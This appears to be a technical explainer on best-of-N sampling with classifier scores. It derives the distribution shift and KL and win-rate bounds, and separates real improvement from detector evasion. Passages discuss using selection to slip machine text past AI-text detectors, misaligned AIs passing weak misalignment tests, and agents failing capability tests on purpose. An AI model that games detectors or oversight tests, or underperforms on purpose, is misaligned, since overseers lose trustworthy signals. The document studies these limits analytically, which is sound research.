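# Best-of-N Sampling With a Classifier as Reward: Evasion, Cost and Transfer to Other Detectors

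## Best-of-N sampling and classifier scores

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without changing the model. A program draws N outputs for the same prompt, scores each one and returns the one with the best score. The score may come from people, a fixed rule or another trained model. Often it comes from a classifier, a model that estimates whether a text has some property, such as toxicity or machine authorship. When the aim is to avoid that property, the output with the best score may really lack it, or the classifier may have misjudged it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

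### How a language model samples text

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

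$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Temperature, written T, controls how adventurous the draw is. The program divides every logit by T before it applies the softmax. In the notation of *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), where z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the first token rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%. At T = 2 the split is 51%, 31% and 19%. Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. As T approaches zero the model always takes its top token, so all N outputs are identical and selecting among them has no effect.

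Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together exceed p. A text that needs a removed token has probability zero, so best-of-N cannot produce it however large N is.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Choose a prompt, a number N and a reference model, meaning the unchanged model that supplies the candidates.
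2. Draw N outputs from the reference model independently, with the same prompt and the same settings each time.
3. Compute a score for each complete output.
4. Return the output with the highest score and discard the rest.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the choice as k* = arg max r(x, y<sub>k</sub>), where x is the prompt, y<sub>k</sub> the k-th candidate and r the score. With N = 1, the procedure is the same as sampling from the reference model. With a larger N, the returned texts follow a different distribution, which has an exact formula, although the model's weights are unchanged. The draws are independent, so the score affects only which candidate is returned, not how the model writes any of them.

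Sources differ on what "rejection sampling" means. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) use it interchangeably with "best-of-n" in *WebGPT*, which describes a system that answers questions by browsing the web. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), rejection sampling also includes training the model on the winning outputs. The chatbot safety filter in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) checks a reply with a classifier and, if the reply fails, substitutes a canned response or a change of subject. This is not best-of-N, because the system never ranks candidates.

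### What a classifier returns

A classifier's output comes in up to three forms. The raw score is a number that is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same classifier. Many systems convert it to a value between 0 and 1 and present that as a probability. A threshold then turns the number into a verdict, flagged or not flagged. Some services return more than one of these forms. For example, the moderation model that OpenAI documents in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm.

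Toxicity filters are the older of the two families of classifier relevant here. Much of the research on them used Perspective API, a free service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

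Researchers disagree about whether a Perspective score is a probability. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of how often models produce toxic text, treated it as one because Jigsaw had calibrated the model, and labelled a text toxic if it scored above 0.5. On this reading, a higher score means more certainty that a text is toxic, but does not measure how severe the toxicity is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reject it because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, a proportion not found in any real stream of comments. If 0.7 is the correct probability in that dataset, but only one comment in a hundred is toxic where the tool is used, then by Bayes' rule the same evidence supports a probability of about 2%.

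Newer classifiers are also poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the confidence a classifier reports and how often it is right. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the gap was about 13 percentage points for Llama Guard 4, 14 for the largest Qwen3Guard model and 16 for the largest ShieldGemma model. The paper's own classifier did best, at just under 9.

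Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the classifier's scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order selects the same candidate. Calibration becomes important when a threshold is used, either to classify a candidate or to decide when to stop sampling.

The second family, AI-text detectors, estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. It reports that Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on examples, while GPTZero measures how predictable the wording is to a language model and how much that predictability varies from passage to passage.

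Detectors differ in whether a high or a low score indicates the target property, meaning whatever the detector is meant to detect. In the comparison of detectors in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), the open-source detector Binoculars flags a text as machine-written when its score is below 0.85, while ImBD flags a text when its score is 0.5 or more. To keep "best" unambiguous, every score below is expressed so that **a higher score means the detector finds less of the target property**. Binoculars scores already follow this convention, but a toxicity probability of 0.9 becomes 0.1.

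### Error rates and AUROC

Call a text positive if it has the target property. The true-positive rate is the share of positive texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative texts that it flags by mistake. With TP, FN, FP and TN for the counts of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives,

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad\text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

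A false negative, or more plainly a "false pass", is a positive text that the detector lets through. Best-of-N selection relies on these errors.

Suppose an AI-text detector scores nine texts:

| Who wrote it | Scores (higher = less machine-like) |
|---|---|
| Machine | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 |
| Human | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 |

If the detector flags every text that scores below 0.5, it catches three of the four machine texts, a true-positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five human texts, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the same detector's threshold to 0.25 eliminates the false positive but reduces the true-positive rate to 50%.

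AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks texts without fixing a threshold. Lower scores are more suspicious here, so AUROC is the probability that a random positive (machine) text scores lower than a random negative (human) one. The table gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one machine text and one human text. The machine text scores lower in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

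Now suppose that the four machine texts are candidates for one prompt. Best-of-4 returns the one that scored 0.7, the only one the detector wrongly passed. The detector catches three of the four machine texts but misses the one that is returned. The example is small and chosen for clarity, but the concern is general, because error rates describe typical texts and best-of-N selects an atypical one. An AUROC measured on a mixed collection also doesn't guarantee that the classifier will rank N answers to one prompt well, since those answers resemble each other far more than two random documents do.

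Even before any selection, a detector with a decent AUROC can catch almost no machine texts at a threshold that flags only 1% of human texts. Researchers often report the true-positive rate at that threshold because false accusations are harmful, and *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for AI-text detectors, leads with it because AUROC can hide this weakness. The results in *MELD* (2026), on a test set that includes texts altered to avoid detection, show how much the two measures can differ. GPTZero had an AUROC of 0.99 and caught 93% of machine texts at 1% false positives. The open-source detector RADAR had an AUROC of 0.82 and caught 43% at the same threshold.

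These figures depend on both the detector and the kind of text. Epoch AI ran three detectors on 495 human passages, all from before 2022, and on AI passages from three recent models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. When the AI passages came from a plain short prompt, no detector missed more than 2 of 297. When the models had five samples of an author's writing to imitate, the detectors missed 30, 32 and 53 of 297. The miss rates also depend on how "Mixed" verdicts, which Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return, are counted. Epoch AI counted them as misses. Counting them as detections would cut Pangram's miss rate on the imitations from 10% to 6%.

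A detector's ranking can reverse on text far from its training data. On Kazakh text, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found a public detector with an AUROC of 0.292, which means that it usually ranked human writing as more machine-like than machine writing. It flagged 81% of human passages. Even with thresholds reset to give 1% false positives on Kazakh development text, none of the public detectors in the study caught more than 1.3% of machine passages.

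### Selecting and held-out detectors

The selecting detector is the classifier whose score determines which candidate to keep. A held-out detector is a classifier or human judge that evaluates the kept outputs but played no part in choosing them. The selecting detector's score on the winner is bound to look good because the procedure maximises it, so evidence of a real gain has to come from a held-out detector.

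In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered text with a BERT-based toxicity classifier, then evaluated the results with Perspective API and human raters. They used a separate classifier for filtering so that Perspective would not be used to both select and evaluate the text. Their program drew up to four continuations of a prompt and stopped at the first with a toxicity probability below 0.01. If none qualified, it returned the least toxic of the four. The procedure is similar to best-of-4 but not identical, because it can stop early.

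Although one classifier was held out, the two are related. Jigsaw built Perspective and also released Civil Comments, the dataset used to train the BERT classifier. The two classifiers may therefore share blind spots, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

Best-of-N sampling with a toxicity filter can select an output that really is non-toxic, because only some of a model's continuations are toxic. When an AI-text detector is used to select instead, any output that passes is a false negative, because every candidate is machine-written. Selection can change the style of the chosen output but not its authorship.

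### Where the method came from

Ranking samples with a classifier slightly predates the name "best-of-N". *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) mainly studied a way to steer a model while it writes. One of its baselines instead drew several samples from an unmodified GPT-2 and kept the one that a classifier ranked highest. This worked fairly well for sentiment. Human judges found the intended sentiment in 41.5% of the selected texts, up from 19.3% for single samples, and a separate classifier trained on other data found it in 62.2%, up from 52.2%. For topic, where the score came from a word list, the human figure rose only from 11.1% to 15.8%. The paper attributes the difference to how often the unmodified model produces the wanted kind of text.

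*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "best-of-N". They drew N summaries at temperature 0.7, with N from 8 to 512, and kept the one scored highest by a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. The method was appealing because the model that wrote the summaries needed no further training. A year later, Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 or 64 candidates at temperature 0.8. People preferred the best-of-64 answers of their largest model to its single answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers produced after reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model.

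Toxicity researchers took up the idea in the same period. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) generated ten continuations with GPT-2 and returned the one a classifier scored as least toxic, which amounts to best-of-10 sampling. The method did poorly on toxic prompts because GPT-2 rarely continued them in a non-toxic way. Dathathri and colleagues had met the same limit with topics, since selection can only find what the reference model already writes.

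Best-of-N sampling has outlasted those models. Beirami and colleagues describe it as simple, popular and effective, and list uses that range from producing training data to bypassing a model's safeguards. Using a classifier as the score raises three questions: what selection changes in the output texts, how many samples a given improvement requires, and whether a detector or reader with no part in the selection would also find the improvement.

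## How selection changes the distribution of outputs

How much selection changes a text's probability depends on how its score ranks among the scores of all the texts the reference model could write for the same prompt, and an exact formula converts that rank into the new probability.

### The best-of-N formula

Fix a prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the reference model writes the text y. Let F(y) be the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than y, and F<sup>−</sup>(y) the share that score strictly lower. For a model with finitely many possible outputs, no two of which have the same score, Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N returns y with probability

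$$p_N(y)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$$

The winner scores no higher than y exactly when all N draws do. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability F(y)<sup>N</sup>. Likewise, the winner scores strictly lower than y with probability F<sup>−</sup>(y)<sup>N</sup>. The difference is the probability that the winner's score equals y's. Without ties, only y has that score, so this is the probability that y wins.

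Beirami and colleagues use a toy model with just three outputs, which have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from the lowest score to the highest. F is then 0.3, 0.9 and 1, and F<sup>−</sup> is 0, 0.3 and 0.9. With N = 4, the middle output has probability 0.9<sup>4</sup> − 0.3<sup>4</sup> = 0.648. The other entries follow in the same way:

| N | Lowest score | Middle score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
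| 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 72% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 34.4% |
| 16 | under 0.001% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| 64 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

As N increases, the middle output first becomes more common and then becomes rare. At N = 2, the probability of the worst output falls by 21 percentage points, and more than half of that goes to the middle output. With few samples, best-of-N therefore mostly avoids bad scores, and the best score dominates only with many more samples.

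In *BOND*, a paper on training a model to imitate best-of-N, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show that the best-of-N distribution solves a standard reinforcement learning problem. The reward in that problem is essentially the logarithm of F(y), the fraction of the original model's outputs that score no higher than y. This logarithm is 0 for the best text, −0.7 for a median one and −4.6 for one at the first percentile, and it keeps falling below that. The reward therefore rises much more when a text moves from the bottom of the ranking to the middle than when it moves from the middle to the top. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the objective harder to exploit than a raw reward.

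### What selection cannot do

The formula also limits how much any one text can gain. With no ties, F(y) − F<sup>−</sup>(y) is just p(y), so the difference of powers factors into

$$p_N(y)=p(y)\left[F(y)^{N-1}+F(y)^{N-2}F^-(y)+\dots+F^-(y)^{N-1}\right]$$

The bracket has N terms, each at most 1, so **selection can make an output at most N times as likely as it was**. In the toy model, the top output becomes 3.4 times as likely at N = 4 and 8.1 times as likely at N = 16. An output that the reference model cannot write, with p(y) = 0, stays at zero whatever its score.

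The cap applies to kinds of text as well as to single texts, because the winner can be of a given kind only if at least one of the N draws is. If one output in 1,000 is a false pass, best-of-16 returns a false pass at most 1.6% of the time. The actual rate depends on how highly the detector scores false passes.

Real texts are long, so any particular one is extremely improbable, which makes F and F<sup>−</sup> almost equal and the bracket close to N·F(y)<sup>N−1</sup>. This expression is exact when scores are continuous. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) use such a case in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, with outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. With N = 16, only texts in the top 17% of scores become more likely. A text at the 99th percentile becomes 13.8 times as likely and one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, while a median text becomes about 2,000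 times less likely.

Ties are common in practice, for instance when a classifier rounds its scores or gives many texts the same maximum score. The formula then gives the total probability of the tied group. If the program picks at random among the tied candidates, the texts in the group keep their relative probabilities from the reference model.

Sessa and colleagues point out that running best-of-N on the winners of best-of-N is the same as running best-of-N² once. For example, running best-of-4 four times and then picking the best of the four winners is equivalent to running best-of-16.

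### How far the distribution moves

A single number for the total shift is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the change in probability over the texts that selection returns:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_N\,\|\,p)=\sum_y p_N(y)\,\ln\frac{p_N(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses it to measure how much optimisation a procedure has applied, whether or not the result is any good. For best-of-N it has a simple upper bound:

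$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_N\,\|\,p)\le \ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The bound is about 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 4.55 for N = 256. Raising e to the power of the divergence gives the geometric mean of how many times as likely the winners are under best-of-N as under the reference model. At 1.84 nats, they are about six times as likely. Because the bound grows with the logarithm of N, large shifts require a very large N. OpenAI puts the N needed for 10 nats at around 60,000.

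The expression comes from the continuous case, where the ratio of new to old probability is N·u<sup>N−1</sup> and u is the selected output's rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. Because u is the largest of N uniform random fractions, its logarithm averages −1/N. The average log ratio is therefore exactly ln N − (N−1)/N.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence for language models. Researchers had for several years treated it as exact for these models too, including in the early work on summarisation and on WebGPT. The simplest counterexample in the proof paper is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As N grows, the probability that best-of-N returns the higher-scoring output rises from 1/2 towards 1, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The three-output model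 also stays below the bound, with a divergence of 0.45 nats at N = 4 and 1.49 at N = 16.

The shortfall comes from repeated draws. If two of the N candidates are the same text, the second adds no new option, so the selection is weaker than it would be with N distinct candidates. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows where the shortfall arises, using a more general proof that, unlike the earlier one, covers tied scores and continuous outputs. The proof starts with idealised scores that never tie, for which the formula is exact, then maps them onto the real model's outputs. Mapping a range of scores onto the same text loses information, and losing information can never increase a KL divergence.

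For most long texts, the formula overstates the divergence by a negligible amount. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ. With N = 16 and no output more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The error can be larger for short factual answers. When they tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on the question "What is the capital of France?", they found the formula loose even at N of about 20, because the model has few likely ways to answer. The divergence levels off once there are no better outputs left to find.

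The bound does not depend on what the score measures. Selecting by an arbitrary number computed from each text's letters would move the distribution just as far as selecting by a good toxicity classifier. The KL divergence therefore limits how much the outputs can have changed, but it does not show whether they got better or worse.

### How far the selected score moves

Beirami and colleagues also bound the win rate, the chance that the best-of-N output scores higher than a single fresh draw from the reference model, with a tie counted as half a win:

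$$\text{win rate}\le\frac{N}{N+1}$$

The best of N texts wins against one more text drawn from the same model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. All N + 1 texts are equally likely to have the top score, so the opponent has it once in N + 1 times. Ties count as half a win and lower the win rate. In the three-output model, the win rate at N = 4 is 72%, against a bound of 80%. It can never pass 95%, because a tenth of the opponents are already the best possible output and can only be tied.

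This win rate is measured by the score used for selection, and other judges may disagree. At N = 64 the bound is 98.5%, and the measured rate should be close to that because long answers rarely tie. Yet people preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to its single answers only 68% of the time.

A win rate shows how often the score improves but not by how much. For the size of the gain, a useful model is a score that follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, across the candidates for one prompt. The average score of the winner is then the expected maximum of N normal draws. For a standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1,

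$$E[\max]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,N\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,\phi(x)\,dx$$

where φ is the bell curve's density and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. The factor N·Φ<sup>N−1</sup> is the same reweighting as before, with Φ in place of F. As *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) explains, a computer has to evaluate such an integral numerically. A University of Washington table gives 0.56 for N = 2, 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. For larger samples, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer the approximation (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>, which gives 3.24 for N = 1,000. A simulation in SAS's *Extreme values* (2019), with 5,000 samples of 1,000 draws each, came out at about 3.2.

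| N | KL bound (nats) | Win-rate bound | Expected maximum (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 2.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 |

Multiplying the last column by a real score's standard deviation and adding the score's mean converts it to that score's units, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows. The standard deviation should be measured among candidates for the same prompt. A detector may give very different scores to a news report and a poem, but if 16 answers to one question all score within a narrow band, best-of-16 can change the score only slightly.

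The normal model suits a detector's raw score better than a score limited to the range 0 to 1. Suppose the raw score is the log-odds that a text lacks the target property, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate with the average score then has a 50% probability of lacking the property. At N = 16, the winner's average score is 1.77, which corresponds to a probability of 85%. If most candidates already score 0.99 on the 0-to-1 scale, the winner can score at most 0.01 higher.

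Mroueh connects the score gain to the KL divergence. If the score's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's with standard deviation σ, then any method that moves the model by a given divergence can raise the average score by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

If scores are normally distributed, a KL divergence of 1.84 nats allows the mean score to rise by at most 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 raises it by 1.77. Reinforcement learning with the same KL divergence could not do much better. Heavier tails would allow larger gains, because a few outputs would have scores far above the rest.

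Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove a related result about the whole distribution, not only the average score. As texts grow longer, best-of-N and the ideal KL-constrained reinforcement learning solution become indistinguishable per token if each token depends only on a limited amount of preceding text and the score is a sum of local contributions. The score from a classifier that judges a text as a whole may not be such a sum. The theorem also requires N to grow exponentially with the length of the text, so it offers little guidance about 16 samples of a full page.

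### Resampling until a text passes

Many filters work with a threshold instead of a ranking. The program draws one text at a time and returns the first that passes, a procedure that Beirami and colleagues call "rewind-and-repeat". Let w be the pass rate, meaning the probability that a single draw from the reference model passes. Then

$$p_{\text{pass}}(y)=\begin{cases}p(y)/w & \text{if } y \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ fails}\end{cases}$$

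If a filter passes a fraction w of sampled texts, each passing text becomes 1/w times as likely, so passing texts keep their relative probabilities. Because this ratio is the same for every passing text, the KL divergence from the original distribution is ln(1/w). This is 0.69 nats for a filter that passes half of sampled texts and 4.61 nats for one that passes 1%.

In the three-output model, a threshold that rejects only the worst output leaves the middle one at 85.7% and the best at 14.3%, the same 6 to 1 ratio as before filtering. Best-of-N always selects the highest-scoring sample, even when others would also pass the threshold, so best-of-4 cuts that ratio to less than 2 to 1. This additional selection for extreme scores matters when the detector is imperfect.

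The win rate of resampling is 1 − w/2, because the returned text beats every text that fails and has an even chance against another text that passes. With w = 0.16, resampling has the same KL divergence as best-of-16 and a slightly lower win rate (92% versus 94%), but it needs only about six draws on average. If it is allowed 16 draws on average, its win rate rises to 97% and its divergence to 2.77 nats. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-N gives the better score for a given KL divergence from the reference model, while resampling does so for a given amount of computation.

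When the score is only pass or fail, all passing candidates tie. Best-of-N then returns a passing candidate with probability 1 − (1 − w)<sup>N</sup>, where w is the probability that a single draw passes. When it does, the text has the same distribution as under resampling until a draw passes. The four-draw toxicity filter of Welbl and colleagues also behaves like resampling unless all four draws fail.

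### Why perplexity can miss the change

Researchers often check whether an intervention has damaged a language model by measuring its average loss per token on human-written documents. The loss for each token is −ln of the probability the model gives it, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss over a document. For a filtered system, the probabilities should include the effect of the filter. Perplexity computed from the reference model alone will not change, because the model's weights are the same.

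Even a correct calculation can miss a drastic filter. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a version of resampling that always accepts a passing text, accepts a failing text with a small probability ε, and otherwise draws again. The small probability keeps the program from running forever on a prompt where nothing passes. Write c(y) for the chance of accepting y, which is either 1 or ε, and Z for the average of c(y) over the reference model's outputs. The filtered distribution is

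$$p_{\text{filter}}(y)=\frac{p(y)\,c(y)}{Z}$$

Since c(y) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, p<sub>filter</sub>(y) is at least ε·p(y). Taking −ln of both sides and dividing by the document's length of n tokens gives

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln p_{\text{filter}}(y)\;\le\;-\frac{1}{n}\ln p(y)+\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

The filter raises the loss per token by at most ln(1/ε) divided by the document's length in tokens, where ε is the chance that the filter accepts a failing text. This is different from the overall pass rate w. A filter might pass 90% of all texts but accept only one in 100 million failing texts.

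If ε = 10<sup>−8</sup>, ln(1/ε) is 18.4, so for a 1,000-token document the loss rises by at most 0.018 nats per token and the perplexity by less than 2%. Welbl and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags every text that mentions a female actor. The filtered system would almost never write about one, yet its perplexity on a 1,000-token biography of an actress would barely change, because the filter penalises the document once and perplexity averages that penalty over every token. In a 20-token text, the same penalty could add up to 0.92 nats per token, enough to multiply the perplexity by 2.5.

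Best-of-N has no fixed ε, but its penalty is diluted in the same way. From the factor N·F(y)<sup>N−1</sup>, the loss per token on a document y changes by

$$\frac{(N-1)\ln\frac{1}{F(y)}-\ln N}{n}$$

Best-of-16 sampling makes a median-scoring document of 500 tokens about 2,000 times less likely, but this raises its loss by only 0.015 nats per token. For a document in the bottom 0.1%, the rise is 0.20. Averaged over the reference model's own texts, the rise is at most N − 1 − ln N nats per text, according to Mroueh's results. At N = 16 this bound is 12.2 nats, or 0.024 per token over 500 tokens, which would raise the perplexity by about 2.5%. Yet if the classifier flags half of the reference model's outputs, best-of-16 returns a flagged text only when all 16 candidates are flagged, which happens once in 65,536 times.

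Welbl and colleagues measured the loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about four American ethnic groups. Their upper estimates of the increase under best-of-4 ranged from 0.09 to 0.13 nats per token across the groups, including 0.12 for male actors and 0.13 for female actors. They caution that such small, similar increases do not show that a filter treats the groups alike, since a heavily biased classifier could also leave the loss almost unchanged.

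## When a better score is an improvement and when it is evasion

Judging whether a better score means a better text requires comparing the score with the target property itself.

### Defining evasion

The same problem arises when people respond to automated decisions. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a company that screens software engineers partly by their open-source contributions. An applicant who contributes more gets a better score. Miller et al. call this improvement if contributing also makes her a better engineer. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing does not build skill, her score rises while her ability stays the same, and they call it gaming.

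In best-of-N nobody edits a text, so the comparison is between the reference model on its own and the reference model with selection. Evasion is a better detector score without a matching change in the target property. For a detector with a threshold, the rise in the pass rate splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta P(\text{pass})=\Delta P(\text{pass, property absent})+\Delta P(\text{pass, property present})$$

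The last term, the increase in false passes, measures evasion. Suppose a model writes toxic text 40% of the time, and a filter flags 90% of toxic texts and 10% of harmless ones. A single draw is a true pass (harmless and unflagged) 54% of the time and a false pass (toxic and unflagged) 4% of the time. Resampling until a text passes raises these figures to 93.1% and 6.9%. The pass rate rises by 42 percentage points, of which about 3 are evasion. Toxicity falls from 40% to 6.9%, so selection mostly works as intended in this case.

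A detector that relies on superficial cues can still lead to real improvement rather than evasion. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a classifier uses only a side effect of the quality it is meant to measure, yet people still improve that quality because changing it and the side effect together takes less effort than faking the side effect alone. Similarly, a filter that only counts swear words is crude, but if a model's texts without swearing are mostly civil, selecting them reduces toxicity.

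### Properties of the text and properties of its origin

Toxicity belongs to the content of a text. Two identical comments in the same conversation are either both toxic or both harmless.

Whether a text is machine-written depends on its origin. A person or a model could have written "The meeting is on Tuesday", and you can't tell which from the sentence. Every candidate in best-of-N is machine-written, so if an AI-text detector passes 10% of the model's texts as human and resampling raises the pass rate to 100%, the whole 90-point gain is evasion.

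Detectors for misbehaving AI agents have a similar problem. *Misalignment classifiers* argues that intentional misalignment is a property of the relationship between an agent and its trajectory, the record of what it did. If one agent fails a test of dangerous capabilities by mistake and another fails it on purpose, a classifier that is given only their trajectories may be unable to tell them apart.

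The same gain in score can count as evasion for one user and improvement for another. If a journal uses a detector to find out who wrote a submission, a machine text that gets past it has evaded it. But for an editor who only dislikes formulaic prose, a less formulaic machine text is better. Users therefore have to decide which property they care about, such as origin or content, before anyone can say how much of a gain is evasion.

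### MacDermott's argument

For content properties, much depends on whether the candidates can change in response to the test. In March 2025 Matt MacDermott made this point about tests for misalignment, here meaning that an AI has goals its developers did not intend. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on whether developers should train models against detectors of bad behaviour, restates his argument. It has three premises:

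1. Developers have a list of ideas for training an AI, and an idea picked at random produces an aligned AI 10% of the time.
2. They have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail.
3. The test is easy to get around. For any misaligned AI that fails, a tiny change to its weights gives an AI that is still misaligned but passes.

Suppose the developers keep the test until the end of training, discard any AI that fails and try another random idea. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 would be aligned and 900 misaligned. Ninety of each would pass, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. In terms of odds, this is Bayes' rule:

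$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}$$

The odds start at 1 to 9, the test multiplies them by 9, and they end up even.

If the developers instead penalize failing the test in the training objective, training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the penalty. By the third premise, a misaligned AI needs only a small step to pass. Nearly all 900 misaligned AIs would then pass along with the aligned ones, and the chance that a passing AI is aligned would stay near 10%. MacDermott grants that the 10% figure is a guess about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows from the premises by arithmetic.

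He illustrates the difference with two people, Alice and Bob, who each want to give £1,000,000 to someone who speaks French. Both test people by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds". Alice stops people in the street and asks them on the spot, and the first to succeed speaks French. Bob puts up a poster that gives the question and says he is waiting on the next corner. The first person to walk past looks up the translation with ChatGPT and collects the money, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else in the street.

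Best-of-N resembles Alice's method, because every candidate is complete before the detector scores it. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) uses an equivalent of Bob's method for image generators. It modifies images by following the detector's gradient, the direction of change that most improves the score. The modified images may well be better, but the detector's error rates were measured on unmodified images, so they no longer show how often it is wrong about the modified ones.

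MacDermott concedes that resampling helps little when good candidates are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of candidates are good, and good candidates are only twice as likely as bad ones to pass, then passing raises the odds that a candidate is good from 1:99 to 2:99, so about 2% of passing candidates are good. With machine authorship, the share of candidates not written by a machine is zero, and no test can raise that share.

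Experiments with computer code support the part of the argument about resampling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models of that time attempt programming problems, usually at least 200 times per problem on the main benchmark. They then ran the solutions that passed the benchmark's standard tests on a much more thorough set. Resampling until a solution passes the standard tests can never be more accurate than the share of passing solutions that are correct, however much computing power is available. That ceiling was lower for weaker models, as Bayes' rule predicts when good candidates are rarer. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. Most of the effect came from problems with poor standard tests.

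### Testing the premises

The 50% figure assumes that the draws are independent. A commenter on MacDermott's argument doubted this, since alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every candidate is good and a 90% chance that every candidate is bad. Resampling eventually produces a pass either way, so the result is good only 10% of the time, the same as without the test. The number of failures before the pass is still informative. A candidate that passes on the first try has a 50% chance of being good, but one that passes on the second has a 10% chance and one that passes on the third about 1%.

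In best-of-N, the candidates for a single prompt are independent, but prompts differ in difficulty. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-2 rarely continued toxic prompts in a non-toxic way, so a pass on such a prompt deserves more suspicion than a pass on an innocuous one. Many failures before a pass suggest that the prompt is difficult. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in models that train on their own checked solutions to mathematics problems. For a given problem, the chance that a passing solution is wrong depends on the model's ability and the checker's error rate, not on the number of samples. However, when N is large, more solutions pass for problems that the model can barely solve.

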